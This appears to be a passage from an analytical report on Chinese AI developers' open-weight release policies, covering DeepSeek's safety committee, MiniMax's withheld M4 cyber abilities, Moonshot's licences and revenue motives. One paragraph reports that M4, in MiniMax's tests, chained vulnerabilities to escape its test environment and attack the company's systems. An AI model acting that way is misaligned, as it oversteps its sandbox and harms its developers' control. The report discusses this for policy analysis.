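If Moonshot published an even better hacking model while the committee was still deliberating, V5 would drop to L1 without having changed. This makes some sense, because an attacker who can already download Moonshot's model gains little from V5. But it also lets the least careful developer set DeepSeek's standard. Since Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek could in principle treat a model just below the level of Mythos 5 as L1 for cyberattacks.

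The strictest tier would also affect few models now. Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December, so a typical new DeepSeek model would be unlikely to reach L3 in any area. The policy will start to constrain the company when it catches up with the frontier, or when one of its models proves exceptionally capable in a dangerous field.

DeepSeek also judges the safety of its own releases. The committee has at least seven members from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them. The people who test models are supposed to be independent of those who release them. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. 刘 doubted whether companies in such a competitive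 industry would keep voluntary promises when safety conflicted with profit.

Still, the policy provides a way to find out whether an open model is dangerous, which the draft export rules lack. MOFCOM could ask developers for a similar assessment before granting a licence. DeepSeek insisted that it remained committed to open weights, which it said support research, the economy and society's defences against attack.

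### What MiniMax held back from M4

MiniMax launched M4 on the day DeepSeek published its policy. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. MiniMax gave the public version weaker cybersecurity abilities than the model it trained, and plans to give a separate "Cyber" edition only to approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026).

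*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that in MiniMax's own tests, M4 broke modern encryption schemes for which no public attack was known. The model also found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and chained vulnerabilities together to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems. The company strengthened its defences as a result.

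Those findings would be a good reason to keep a model off the internet altogether. MiniMax compromised by selling access to the weaker version now and promising to release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to complete within weeks.

Whether this works depends on how MiniMax weakened M4. If MiniMax only trained the model to refuse, the full ability is still in the weights, and someone who downloads them could probably restore it. AISI warned that people with a model's weights can often reverse this kind of training easily. If MiniMax removed the knowledge, the public version would be safer but perhaps also worse at ordinary programming, since finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit.

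MiniMax's restricted edition is only for Chinese institutions. Anthropic had also limited Mythos to selected organisations, but MiniMax divides users by country, as download limits aimed at foreigners would have done. A security team in Kampala would have to defend its network with the weaker model, even though Xi promised in Shanghai to help developing countries with AI.

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new safety restrictions as well. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the trend was "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". Ma's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which presented the restrictions as a sign that the companies were acting responsibly. Officials are evidently comfortable with this approach, but that doesn't show they ordered it.

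### The cost of giving a model away

Revenue is the other reason to keep a model closed, and models are becoming more expensive to make. In its launch post for M4, MiniMax (2026) said that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of its research and development computing power. For M4, reinforcement learning alone used a fifth as much computing power as initial training. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad, and that adapting the models to Chinese hardware also takes engineers' time. WAIC featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

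Developers need foreign customers because demand at home is weak for everything except video generation, and publishing the weights lets other companies compete for those customers.

A software company that sends Kimi K3 a billion tokens a month and gets 100 million back would owe $4,500 at Moonshot's prices: $3,000 for input, at $3 per million tokens, and $1,500 for output, at $15 per million. If the customer buys from Moonshot, Moonshot receives the full amount but pays to run the model. If the customer buys from another host, and the licence is as permissive as MIT, Moonshot receives nothing. With a 20% share of the host's revenue (a figure chosen only for illustration), Moonshot would receive $900 and need no servers of its own, which could be a good deal for a company short of chips.

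The outside hosts are big enough for this to matter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Fireworks hosts models from many countries, however. The paper also argued that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had pushed Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If so, Chinese developers are giving away something much more valuable than they were in early 2025.

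A licence can help a developer recover some money without closing the model. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot, and when Alibaba later released Qwen 3.8, it asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Such terms leave researchers and most businesses free to use the model. But they depend on the developer's ability to enforce them, and a startup in Beijing may find it difficult to check how much an American host earns from its model.

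Holding the weights back for a few weeks is simpler to enforce. The developer is the only seller, or chooses its partners, while interest in the new model is greatest. It then publishes the weights and gets credit for openness. The delay does users little harm if it is short, but it becomes a form of closure if the open version is always a generation old.

These pressures affect some companies more than others. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can serve many customers itself and sell them other services, which makes keeping its flagship model closed more attractive. DeepSeek, at the other extreme, planned to stay open-weight and can better afford to do so than a startup that depends on API sales. Graylin and colleagues described it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation based on its status as a national champion and expected state support.

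### Safety or revenue

Revenue explains Alibaba's closed models better than security risks do. Webster thought Alibaba most likely kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons, and heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues the same about Alibaba's closed models in general. Alibaba later released the weights of the newer Qwen 3.8 Max and asked hosts for money. If it had closed Qwen 3.6 because the model was dangerous, it should have been even more reluctant to release the newer one.

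Moonshot's delays also look commercial. It released K3's weights by 27 July, as promised, even though the British and American governments had reported four days earlier that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It then published K3.1 Pro, the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests. A company holding weights back mainly for safety would have held that model back for longer than a few weeks. Moonshot may have tested K3.1 Pro privately and judged the risk acceptable, but in its K3 licence it shows much more concern about large hosts than about hackers.

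DeepSeek's policy is harder to explain by revenue. The company releases its open models mainly under the permissive MIT licence, so it earns nothing when others host them, and the new rules do not change that. DeepSeek may be concerned about safety. It may also want to shape whatever test Beijing eventually requires, since it could offer regulators its own procedure as a template if that procedure is reasonable. The policy would also give DeepSeek a respectable reason to close a valuable model later. The company has not yet publicly used the policy to withhold anything, so there has been no chance to judge its motives by how it applies the policy.

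M4 is the clearest case of safety concerns delaying an open release. MiniMax named the abilities that worried it, reduced them in the product it sells, and made the release of the weights depend partly on outside evaluators. A company that only wanted to protect its income would have little reason to weaken the version its customers pay for. MiniMax benefits from being M4's only source until it releases the weights, but at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, M4 costs far less than K3 did at launch, which leaves outside hosts less room to undercut it. If the evaluations end and MiniMax still does not release the weights, revenue will look like a better explanation for M4 too.
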